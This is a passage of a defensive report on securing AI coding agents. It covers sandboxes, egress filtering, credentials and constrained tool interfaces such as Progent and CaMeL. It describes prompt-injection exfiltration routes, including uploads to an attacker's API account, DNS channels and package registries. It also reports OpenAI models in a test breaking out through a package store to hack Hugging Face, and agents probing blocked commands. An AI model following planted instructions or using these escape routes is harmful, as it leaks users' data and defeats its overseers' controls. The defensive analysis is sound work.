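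A more general remedy is to put the entire agent, including its hooks and tool servers, inside one boundary. Anthropic offers a standalone program that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to all of Claude Code, and a container or virtual machine would also work. But the agent still has to write to some of its own configuration, and anything planted there could run unsandboxed the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic therefore advises users to deny writes to configuration paths that can contain code and, after an unattended run, to review whatever remained writable.

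### When part of the sandbox is missing

Sandboxes depend on other components, which are sometimes missing or broken. When that happens, a control fails closed if it stops the action, and fails open if it lets the action continue with less protection or none.

CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, had a tool that ran Python code in a Docker container. If Docker was unavailable, the tool switched to a restricted Python environment that relied on a list of forbidden modules. The list was incomplete, so code could escape. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), vulnerability note VU#221883, describes how an attacker could exploit this weakness through direct or indirect prompt injection.

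CrewAI's developers replied that they had documented the fallback, but conceded that, because it was silent, code might run with less isolation than users expected. They first considered blocking more modules and adding an option to fail closed. By May 2026 they had removed the tool, including its Docker sandbox, and were directing users to external sandboxes. A silent fallback is a problem because someone may have given an agent extra access assuming the strong sandbox was in place, and the agent's ordinary output doesn't show that the sandbox is missing.

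Claude Code also fails open by default. If the platform doesn't support its sandbox, or a required package is missing at start-up, it runs commands unsandboxed under its usual permission rules. A setting makes it exit instead, and Anthropic recommends this for organisations that require sandboxing. On Linux, Codex warns the user when bubblewrap is missing and tries a bundled substitute. On Windows, OpenAI's preferred sandbox mode uses separate accounts with few privileges. OpenAI also offers a weaker sandbox as a fallback, which runs commands with a restricted version of the user's own account.

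Other designs fail closed. Sandlock checks which security features the kernel supports and won't start if they fall below a minimum, which rules out Linux versions before 6.12. Zed won't run a command if a file path changes between the user's approval and the start of the sandbox.

Failing closed can make a product unusable, as happened with Anthropic's Cowork whenever its virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic compromised by moving the agent's loop outside the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond and help diagnose the fault while the code it would have run stays blocked. This is probably a better model for other products than shutting down entirely or running the code without a sandbox. Users have an obvious incentive to switch off a sandbox that regularly stops their work.

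### Damage inside the workspace

An agent must be able to change the project it is working on, so a sandbox can't prevent every harmful change. Prasakis accepts this limit in SideKernel, whose documented risks include the agent reading, editing or destroying anything in the shared folder.

Deletion is the easier problem to handle. OpenAI advises users to commit their work often so they can return to an earlier version. Codex keeps git's folder read-only, which helps protect that history from sandboxed commands. Sandlock can hold back a command's changes to files until someone decides whether to apply or discard them. Cowork's mode without deletion protects files only partly, because an agent that can write to a file can still ruin its contents.

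Harmful additions are more difficult to prevent, because a project's files are often code. A model steered by an injection could alter a build script without breaking any rule of the sandbox. When the developer later built the project in an ordinary terminal, the script would run with the developer's full access. Zed warns of several attacks like this and concludes that sandboxing alone can't stop them all. Running builds and tests inside the sandbox would delay the problem, but most projects eventually move to a colleague's machine or a server, so somebody has to review the changes before then.

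### Fewer interruptions, and their cost

Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, its users could either approve nearly every command or give it full access. A sandbox lets the agent work freely within limits and ask for approval only when it needs to cross them. Anthropic found in its internal use that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

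Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This figure and Anthropic's count different things for different users, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better, and neither measures security. Fewer prompts may help users pay attention to those that remain, but many commands now run without anyone seeing them first, so the user's safety depends more on the sandbox. When Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox, it described even a successful injection as "fully isolated". Its current documentation more cautiously calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary".

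Start-up time matters most when each command gets its own sandbox. Wang and Zheng note that an agent may run commands dozens of times a minute. At 30 commands a minute, a 300-millisecond delay adds up to 9 seconds of waiting per minute, while a 30-millisecond delay adds less than one. NVIDIA considers the overhead of virtualisation modest compared with the time the model takes. That overhead is easier to accept when an environment starts once and serves a whole session. Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines for Cursor on macOS because of their start-up delay and memory use, and containers because they can run only Linux programs.

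Compatibility problems can weaken the sandbox. Docker, most database clients and, on Linux, the Chromium browser in its normal configuration don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. The usual fix is to exempt the command from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. Anthropic advises granting access to one extra folder or network host where that is enough, and keeping any exemptions narrow.

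Vendors also have continuing work to do on their sandboxes. Betts and colleagues spent three months rolling out Cursor's sandbox, with a different implementation for each operating system. The macOS version depends on Seatbelt, which Apple deprecated in 2016. They also had to change the harness, because agents kept retrying blocked commands until the error messages showed which restriction was responsible. Outsiders may find the result hard to judge. Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them, but praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

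Many people who use coding agents don't use a sandbox. Of the 68 users in Prasakis's survey, 26 (38%) were using one and 35 never had. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, the most common complaints were about networking and having to set everything up again, each mentioned by 8 people. Prasakis recruited through professional and university contacts and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the sample worked in security, so sandboxes may be even less common among other developers.

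Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Turning the sandbox on by default, as Codex and Zed do, would reach those 21 even if they don't know it exists.

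## The sandbox: limits on network access and credentials

An attacker who has code running inside a sandbox usually also wants to send it further commands and get data out, both of which normally need a network connection. Egress control can block both by limiting where the agent's processes may send data. The theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise, for example, depended on a single outgoing request.

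NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, which attacks AI agents to test them, often used open network access to set up a reverse shell. This is a connection that lets an outsider run commands directly on the machine. Where outbound connections were tightly restricted, the team could act only by persuading the agent. It had to get past output filters and restart sessions after the agent began refusing, which made its attacks slower and less reliable.

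The team could still get credentials by leading agents to reveal them in the chat, which network rules don't cover. However, this requires seeing the agent's replies, which someone who can only plant text in a file usually can't do.

### Default-deny networking and the proxy

A default-deny network blocks every connection unless a rule permits it. OpenAI keeps the network off in Codex's local sandbox unless the user enables it, and Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of permitted domains.

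Exceptions usually go through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. The proxy is effective only if the agent's processes have no other route to the network. On Linux, Anthropic gives sandboxed commands a separate network environment with no connection to the user's network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each hostname against lists of allowed and denied domains. *Permission Denied*, a 2026 study of coding agents under tight restrictions, uses a similar design and tests it before each agent starts, with probes that try forbidden operations, attempt to get round the restrictions and confirm that permitted operations still work.

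The kernel can force traffic through the proxy, but it can't reliably distinguish installing a package from sending stolen data to an attacker, because both look like an encrypted connection to some address (*AgentBouncer*, 2026). AgentBouncer's proxy therefore examines the method, web address and body of each request.

To do this, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't by default. It relies on the hostname the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the list. Docker gives a similar warning about its own filter. Such filters can also have ordinary bugs. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security company AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data reach unapproved destinations.

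*Silent Egress* (2026) compared a list of permitted domains with a prompt-based defence. With no defence, data leaked in every run. A system prompt hardened against injection reduced this to two-thirds of runs. With the domain list, the model still tried to send data every time, but none got out. The attacker's domain was not on the list, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a permitted domain.

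### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a website, it normally looks up the site's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup is itself an outgoing message that can reach an attacker's server, so a sandbox that blocks connections but allows any lookup can still leak data.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs a service that executes code for agents, and advertised its sandbox mode as complete isolation. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that the mode still allowed DNS queries, which could carry commands in and data out. BeyondTrust published the finding in March and reported in April that AWS had closed the route.

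NVIDIA recommends allowing DNS lookups only through designated, trusted servers, called resolvers. Claude Code's proxy looks up a permitted name itself and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as that of a cloud machine's metadata service. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents. Its proxy also rejects a connection if the name inside it points to a different host.

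### A permitted address or a grant of functions

Files can leave a sandbox through a domain that the agent is permitted to contact. An outside report showed this for Claude Cowork, whose list of permitted domains Anthropic had thought of only as a list of addresses that the agent may contact.

The network filter for Cowork's virtual machine permitted connections to Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use the company's services, because Cowork can't work without it. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes an attack that used this exception. The user gives Claude a document that contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a credential that identifies an account. Claude follows the instructions and uploads one of the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account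 without asking for approval. The filter doesn't block the upload because the API is a permitted destination.

PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku. Opus 4.5 is more resistant to injection, but it also leaked data in a second test. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

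Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain is better understood as allowing every function reachable there. When it allowed its own API, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Checking that a domain's owner is trustworthy is therefore not enough, because an attacker may also be able to open an account there.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to the API and accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A model steered by an injection can still use the API with the session's token, but it can no longer use an attacker's key to switch to the attacker's account.

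SplitBench limits which of the model provider's functions the agent can use, instead of limiting the account. A relay adds the credentials to the agent's requests and by default forwards only requests for the model's output. This prevents one run from leaving files for another in the account's shared storage. It also blocks tools that the provider hosts, such as web search, whose traffic would never pass through SplitBench's proxy. A product could limit both the functions and the account.

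A destination can also have functions its owner never intended. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of its models in an isolated environment with some safeguards disabled. Without any injected instructions, the models exploited a flaw in an internal package store to reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sandbox had no internet access but the package store did, so an agent that could take over the store could use its connection (GitLab, 2026).

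### Package registries and code hosts

Coding agents often need a package registry, a public store from which they install other people's code. But registries also accept uploads. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* points out that anyone with a free account can publish to npm, the registry for JavaScript, so an agent steered by injected instructions could publish private data there.

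Harmful code can also enter the sandbox through a package registry. NVIDIA's red team found that asking an agent to install a malicious package remained a very effective attack, because the request looks like normal development work. The team recommends allowing installs only from validated repositories and blocking those from arbitrary web addresses by default.

Limiting the types of request an agent can make can help prevent uploads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that restricts Codex's cloud agent to three request methods generally used for reading, which should allow downloads and block publishing. Read requests can still leak some information through the addresses they contain.

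*Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of training a model, describes finer rules that cover the host, path and method of each request. Even these rules need care, because a service that is working normally can offer more than a task requires. In some Go programming tasks, the public package service offered later versions of the project the agent was working on, which could contain the solution.

Another option is to download packages before the agent starts. Codex's cloud version does this, and Avalon-M1 can change a sandbox's network policy between setup and the agent's first command. Once the network is closed, the agent can't fetch dependencies it later discovers it needs. A harmful package could also run its installer during setup, while the network is still open.

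Code hosts are harder to restrict because agents often need to write to them. Anthropic and Docker both warn that allowing access to github.com can let data out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) acknowledges that a manipulated agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests or comments. GitHub's own Agentic Workflows give the agent much narrower access than the whole site, letting it read from GitHub but only propose changes. After the agent stops, ordinary code checks that the workflow allows each proposed operation, limits the number of operations and removes secrets from their content.

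Ready-made domain lists save users from working all this out, but they grant broad access. OpenAI's optional list for common dependencies has about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. *Permission Denied* uses a list of 205, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. Most of the names are familiar to developers, but listing everything an agent could do at all of these domains would be very difficult.

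### Keeping credentials out of reach

A stolen credential can give an attacker access to other systems long after the sandbox has been shut down. The risk is greatest with a fixed API key, which works for anyone who has it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the service receiving the key can't tell the intended agent's calls from injected ones.

NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task needs. Many programs instead inherit their keys through environment variables, settings that one process passes to another. This practice is reasonable on a server that runs only its owner's code, but an agent with command-line access can print the variables. Claude Code can remove named variables and block named credential files, but it has no built-in list of what to protect.

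When a task needs access, a credential broker can hold the long-lived credentials and issue short-lived tokens with limited permissions. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also binds each token to the identity of the agent that receives it, so a stolen copy doesn't work elsewhere. Alternatively, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the real key to each request. The healthcare design in *Caging the Agents* (2026) puts this proxy in a separate container that also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which can expire or end without affecting the user's own access.

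These arrangements leave a steered agent with different powers:

| What the sandbox holds | What a steered agent could still do |
|---|---|
| No credentials | Use any reachable service that needs no login |
| A long-lived key | Use all the access it gives, or leak it for use elsewhere until someone revokes it |
| A short-lived, limited token | Misuse the permitted access, or leak the token for use until it expires |
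| A short-lived, limited token bound to the agent | Misuse the permitted access until the token expires |
| No key, but access to a proxy that adds one | Make any request the proxy accepts |

The last arrangement has a weakness if the proxy will send the key to any server. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, warns that a compromised agent could make such a proxy send the key to an attacker's server. The proxy should therefore send each key only to the servers it is meant for.

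Claude Code has an option that gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the credential. The proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to hosts that the user has named for that credential. If the user names none, the proxy generally substitutes it for every permitted host. The option depends on an experimental feature that decrypts traffic. If Claude Code can't find the secret in a file using the pattern the user supplied, it leaves the file readable by default.

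### When the job needs a powerful credential

Some agents have to change important systems, for example to deploy software or manage cloud servers. McKerchar points out that a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from abusing the credentials it needs for its job, and that an agent can misuse a service without seeing the key. Short-lived tokens don't solve this either, since a command that deletes a database may take only seconds.

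An agent's credentials often grant more access than its job requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the default role in a starter toolkit for AWS's agent service could include full access to the account's stored secrets and read access to all its storage buckets. An agent that only analyses a few files should have neither. Anthropic notes that organisations can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data.

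If the agent needs the power, its operator can restrict what it reads. McKerchar describes the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change things outside itself. A deployment agent does the last two, so it should not also read bug reports from strangers. One agent could write a fix from the report, a person could review the code, and a second agent could deploy it. This is slower, and the protection depends on the review, because the second agent will run whatever code it receives.

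### Tools that act outside the sandbox

The sandbox's network rules don't cover every tool an agent can use. Claude Code's domain list, for instance, doesn't apply to the built-in tool that fetches web pages. A remote tool server runs on somebody else's machine, so a local proxy can control whether the agent contacts the server, but not where the server then sends the data.

Remote tools are also harder to check. Anthropic explains that a user can inspect a local tool and pin its version, whereas a remote tool can change after the user has approved it. It recommends trying unfamiliar remote tools with fake data first. If an injected prompt leads an agent to leak data through an authorised tool, the log may show only a successful call. Limiting the tool's own account and permissions is a more dependable protection.

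### What a closed network costs and leaves open

Blocking network access doesn't prevent damage inside the workspace. Egress control also can't filter requests to a permitted service by whether the user wanted them.

Blocking the network hampers an agent that needs to search the web or try unfamiliar services. McKerchar adds that every new integration requires a change to the list, and that network controls can fail in ways that are hard to debug. For example, most database clients in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect even to permitted hosts, because they ignore the proxy settings. Avalon-M1 makes restrictions easier to work with by returning the reason for each refusal, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. It also has a mode that records what a policy would block without blocking it, which helps developers find missing entries before they enforce the list.

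Letting users approve new destinations as they arise is more flexible, but the approval can last too long. In Claude Code, an ordinary "yes" opens a host for the rest of the session. NVIDIA argues that tools should never save such approvals, because an attacker could exploit one that the user gave for a legitimate purpose. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, comes closer to that advice by opening approved hosts for one command only.

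For a task with known dependencies, such as fixing a bug in an established project, installing them first and then cutting off network access should hardly limit the agent. Research tasks are much harder to confine this way, so for them it makes more sense to keep private files and credentials out of the sandbox and allow wider access to the web.

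## Constrained execution interfaces: what the agent is able to ask for

Network rules can stop an agent from reaching unlisted servers, but they usually can't filter requests to a permitted service by whether the user wanted them. A constrained execution interface can be more selective because it lets the agent request only a fixed set of operations.

The interface limits what the agent can ask for, while a sandbox limits what running code can reach. Suppose an agent's only connection to Slack is a tool that posts to one channel. A model steered by an injection can post nonsense there, but it can't write to another channel, because the interface offers no way to request it. A sandbox that allows connections to Slack's domain would probably let both messages through. But once the interface accepts a request to run a program, it can't control what the program does. Christodorescu and colleagues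 list restricting an agent's actions and sandboxing its tools as separate measures, and a system can have either one without the other.

The designs below run from the loosest to the tightest.

| Design | What the agent submits | What a steered model can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Free shell | Any command, as text | Anything the user's account can do |
| List of permitted commands | Text that matches a pattern | Anything the permitted programs can do |
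| Typed tools | A named operation with checked parameters | Any of the operations, with any values that pass the checks |
| Privilege rules | A tool call that also matches rules for the current task | Any call within the rules |
| Restricted interpreter | A program written before the agent reads outside text | Influence over the data in planned calls, but no new calls |

### Lists of permitted commands

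An unrestricted shell hardly constrains the agent. It offers one operation with one text parameter, which can contain a whole program.

A harness with a list of permitted commands compares each proposed command with patterns written by a user or administrator. Claude Code users, for example, can allow every command that begins with a certain program's name. The check is deterministic, but it examines the command's text, while the harm depends on what the program does. Attackers have repeatedly used permitted programs to run code that nobody intended, as past cases in MITRE's *CWE-88*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, show.

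Listing what is forbidden is usually worse than listing what is allowed, as the gaps in Semantic Kernel's and CrewAI's blocklists showed. MITRE says blocklists can still help spot possible attacks and reject obviously malformed input.

### Typed tools and the separation of options from data

A typed tool is a named operation whose parameters have declared types, such as a number or a path inside the project. A search tool might run the same program a developer would run from the command line, but the agent supplies only the phrase and the folder, and the tool's code sets everything else.

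If the tool starts the program by pasting the agent's values into a line of text and giving that line to a shell, the shell may treat punctuation in a value as the start of another command. The tool can avoid this by starting the program directly and passing each value as a separate item in a list of arguments. MITRE rates this approach as highly effective.

The program still has to separate options from data in the list, and by convention it usually treats an item that begins with a hyphen as an option. CWE-88 covers the resulting weakness, argument injection, in which software builds a command without properly delimiting the intended arguments. The attacker changes how the intended command behaves without adding a second one.

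MITRE gives the example of a small program that lists a file whose name the user provides. The program accepts only letters, digits and hyphens (and, in the code as printed, underscores), which is enough to block the usual tricks with shell punctuation and folder paths. But a name that starts with a hyphen passes the check, and the listing program reads it as options. In the example, this produces a listing of everything in the folder and its subfolders. MITRE suggests three repairs:

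- use the programming language's own functions instead of starting another program;
- insert the marker that many programs recognise as the end of the options, so that everything after it counts as data;
- require the name to begin with a letter or digit.

A value can also have the right form and still be wrong. If a field should contain a colour, "boat" passes a check for letters but isn't a colour. MITRE therefore recommends checking a value's type, whether it falls within the allowed range, and whether it is consistent with related fields. It also recommends converting a value to its standard form before checking it, because an encoded value may look harmless until a later component decodes it.

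Typed tools can tightly restrict what an agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an "action selector", a model that translates the user's request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results, so text planted in them can't influence it. A customer-service chatbot could use this to fetch a link to the customer's last order. A coding agent can't work this way, because it has to read the error messages from one command before it can choose the next.

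### When permission to run one program is permission to run any

An interpreter is a program that runs code written in a particular language, such as Python. If a rule allows every command that starts the Python interpreter, the agent can run any Python program, including one that starts other programs. The rule therefore permits almost everything that an unrestricted shell does, even though it names only one program.

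Many users have written rules like this. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters that were "essentially equivalent in practice". Anthropic doesn't say whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule allowed practically everything. In the second, 48% did, or about 24% of all active users. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

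Anthropic published the figures while explaining why it was replacing manual approval with a classifier as the default, so it had a reason to show that hand-written rules work badly. But even the lower reading means nearly a quarter of active users had a command list that restricted very little. Most of them probably added an interpreter rule so they could stop approving the same routine command.

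In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Less obviously, permission to run a repository's tests can let an attacker run arbitrary code, even if the tool takes no parameters to inject into. Tests are code, and a coding agent can normally edit them, so a steered model can write what it likes into a test file and then ask to run it. The same is true of build scripts. Even if the agent can't edit the tests, an outside contributor may have written them.

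Permissions therefore have to be judged together. Editing files and running the tests are each reasonable to allow, but together they amount to an unrestricted shell. A useful check is whether someone with only the agent's tools could run code of their own choosing. If so, the sandbox has to limit what that code can do.

### Rules that depend on the task

Even well-designed tools can be too broad for a particular job. An agent that manages email needs to be able to send messages, but not while it is only summarising unread ones.

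Older systems had an easier version of this problem. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps, whose developers know what the app is for and can declare its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent has no fixed purpose until the user gives it a task. If the task is to comment on issue 745, the agent needs access to that issue and its comment box, and nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. The harness could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, untrusted text in it may influence the new permissions.

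*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with rules that change during the task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool and can set conditions on the arguments. Ordinary code checks every call. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over those that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent then receives an error message explaining the refusal, so it can try something else.

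A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before any outside text arrives. It can later propose changes in response to tool results, some of which may be hostile. Progent therefore applies a new policy automatically only if it allows no calls that the current policy doesn't. To check this, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be met, looks for a call that only the new policy would allow. If there is one, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

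In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the policy model proposes access to email-reading and Slack tools. Somebody has to approve this expansion of the policy. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy narrows automatically to messages for that person. One of the emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the agent tries to follow them, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. If the planted instructions also cause the policy model to propose such a rule, the solver detects another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

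The guarantee is only that permissions never grow without approval, so they can still be wrong at any given moment. Before the policy narrowed to one Slack recipient, for instance, the agent could have written to others. The approver also has to distinguish the expansion that Alice's list requires from the one the attacker wants, although both come from emails.

### How well the rules worked

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining the share of tasks completed. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

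In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The low attack success rates therefore depend partly on the policy model not proposing harmful rules, which is a probabilistic protection. When the researchers kept the initial rules fixed, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from rules written before the agent had read anything hostile. When people reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so reviewing them took little effort.

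*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand. It also notes that hostile tool results may cause an update to relax the limits. The solver prevents this only if the approver rejects the harmful expansions. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

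For a coding agent, the main difficulty is the shell. Progent can match patterns in a tool's arguments, but if the tool is a shell and the argument is a line of text, the rule is effectively an entry in a list of permitted commands. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, but tested it on AgentDojo's office tasks. They also warn that when Progent runs as a proxy between the agent and its external tools, it can't control the agent's built-in tools. Developers can control the built-in tools by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

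### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted data can't change

Progent lets an agent choose its next step after reading outside text and then checks the choice. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the agent plan every step before it reads any. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a study that shares an author with the original CaMeL paper, describe how it works:

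1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a Python program that specifies which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. A restricted interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns data, the interpreter stores it in a variable, and the planning model never sees what the variable contains.
3. If the task requires reading the data, for example to summarise it, the program passes it to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools. Planted instructions can change what it writes but can't make it do anything else.
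4. The interpreter keeps track of which data each value came from, including values that the quarantined model produced.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their origins against security policies. A policy could, for instance, forbid an email that contains private data if the recipient isn't authorised to read it.

Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the program runs. If the plan is to open an issue whenever a log contains an error, an attacker who can write to the log can make the agent open an issue, but can't add a step that sends an email. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

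Fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the content of a planned step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email. CaMeL's policies can prevent some harm of this kind, such as leaks of private data, because they depend on where a value came from, but they don't ensure that the schedule in the email is accurate.

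Tracking where data came from is also difficult once a model has rewritten it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that origin labels can be lost when models paraphrase or combine their inputs. Treating everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted is safer but could block much of an agent's useful work.

Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the required steps are written in untrusted data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of such designs. Alice's to-do list is one example, and a request to follow a project's setup guide is another. CaMeL's planner can't read the guide, so it can't turn the instructions into calls. Progent can adapt, but somebody then has to decide whether the new permissions are justified.

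The guarantee may also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a third sent the message. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database could therefore reach the third agent's planning model, which added an email to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their multi-agent benchmark, run without additional security policies, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0.0% with the fix.

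### CaMeL's results, old and new

In its original evaluation, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL had an attack success rate of 0% and completed 53.6% of tasks without attacks and 54.5% under attack. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) quote these figures in *Indirect Prompt Injections* but could not fully reproduce them. In their own runs, an undefended agent completed 83.0% of tasks without attacks and 50.0% under attack, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL therefore seems to have made the agent much less useful without attacks but no less useful under attack.

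The 0% is limited evidence of security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got the same score on AgentDojo with a language model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results, although a filter of this kind offers no guarantee. With the filter, the agent completed 74.1% of tasks when it was not under attack. The researchers concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust its separation of plan from data, because it would still hold against stronger attacks of the same kind.

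In a November 2026 comparison, Kashyap and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.1 on an agent that works by issuing shell commands, which is closer to what coding agents do. They were testing a rival kernel-level defence of their own.

| | Attack scenarios defended | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.7% | 98.4% |
| CaMeL | 54.8% | 77.0% |

CaMeL also raised a false alarm in 4.7% of harmless runs (2 of 43). It clearly helped, but it failed in nearly half of the scenarios and stopped the agent from completing about a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise do.

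Kashyap and colleagues scored strictly, running each scenario five times and counting it as lost if the attack succeeded even once. Of the 126 scenarios, 15 put the malicious instruction in the user's own task, which CaMeL trusts by design. If CaMeL lost all 15, it defended 69 of the other 111, or 62%.

A more serious doubt is whether CaMeL suited the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues note that it assumes tools with clear meanings, such as "send email". An agent with only a shell has none, and Kashyap and colleagues' account of the comparison doesn't explain how they adapted CaMeL to it. If one operation in the plan runs any text as a command, and part of that text comes from untrusted data, the fixed plan offers little protection. The result is therefore better evidence about CaMeL on a shell-based agent than about CaMeL with well-defined tools.

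CaMeL also takes a lot of work to adopt. Kashyap and colleagues point out that it replaces the usual tool-calling system with a custom interpreter, so developers can't simply add it to an existing agent. Progent only needs a check between the agent and its tools.

### Does a grammar for shell commands add security?

Another approach keeps the shell but restricts the text the model can generate. A language model writes a command one token at a time, scoring each possible next token. In grammar-constrained generation, software rules out tokens that would violate a grammar, which is a formal description of valid commands, and the model chooses from the rest.

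*Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, by NVIDIA's red team, reports tests of the method with 13 small models on 299 command-line tasks. The average success rate rose from 62.5% to 75.2%. The weakest model improved most, from 16.7% to 59.2%. On tasks that combined several commands or used loops, the average fell slightly, from 69.4% to 69.0%.

These tests measured competence and included no attacks. A model steered by an injection can write a harmful command with perfect syntax, and NVIDIA states that the grammar isn't meant to prove that the commands it accepts are safe. The researchers generated their grammars from the programs' own documentation, so the grammar for a program with hundreds of options allows hundreds of options.

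A grammar adds security only if somebody writes a policy into it. NVIDIA suggests requiring encrypted web addresses and time limits on network commands, and leaving out destructive options. Such rules would be deterministic, but like a list of permitted commands, they would control the text of a command and not what the program does. They would also have to apply without exception. In NVIDIA's experiment, if a command failed a syntax check, the model tried again without the grammar. Retrying this way is sensible for completing more tasks, but it would let a command bypass any policy in the grammar. NVIDIA also recommends running the commands in a sandbox.

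### Open-ended work and narrow tools

The obvious objection to constrained interfaces is that programming is open-ended. Nobody can list in advance all the commands needed to find an unfamiliar bug, and an agent that can't run new code can't test its own work. Kashyap and colleagues make this argument against defences that require a list of allowed actions before the task begins.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and their designs deliberately prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks. The safest design they consider for a software engineering agent would show the agent outside code and documentation only as a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. Planted instructions would be unlikely to get through, but the agent would also lose the explanations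 and examples that programmers rely on, and it could hardly debug code it wasn't allowed to read.

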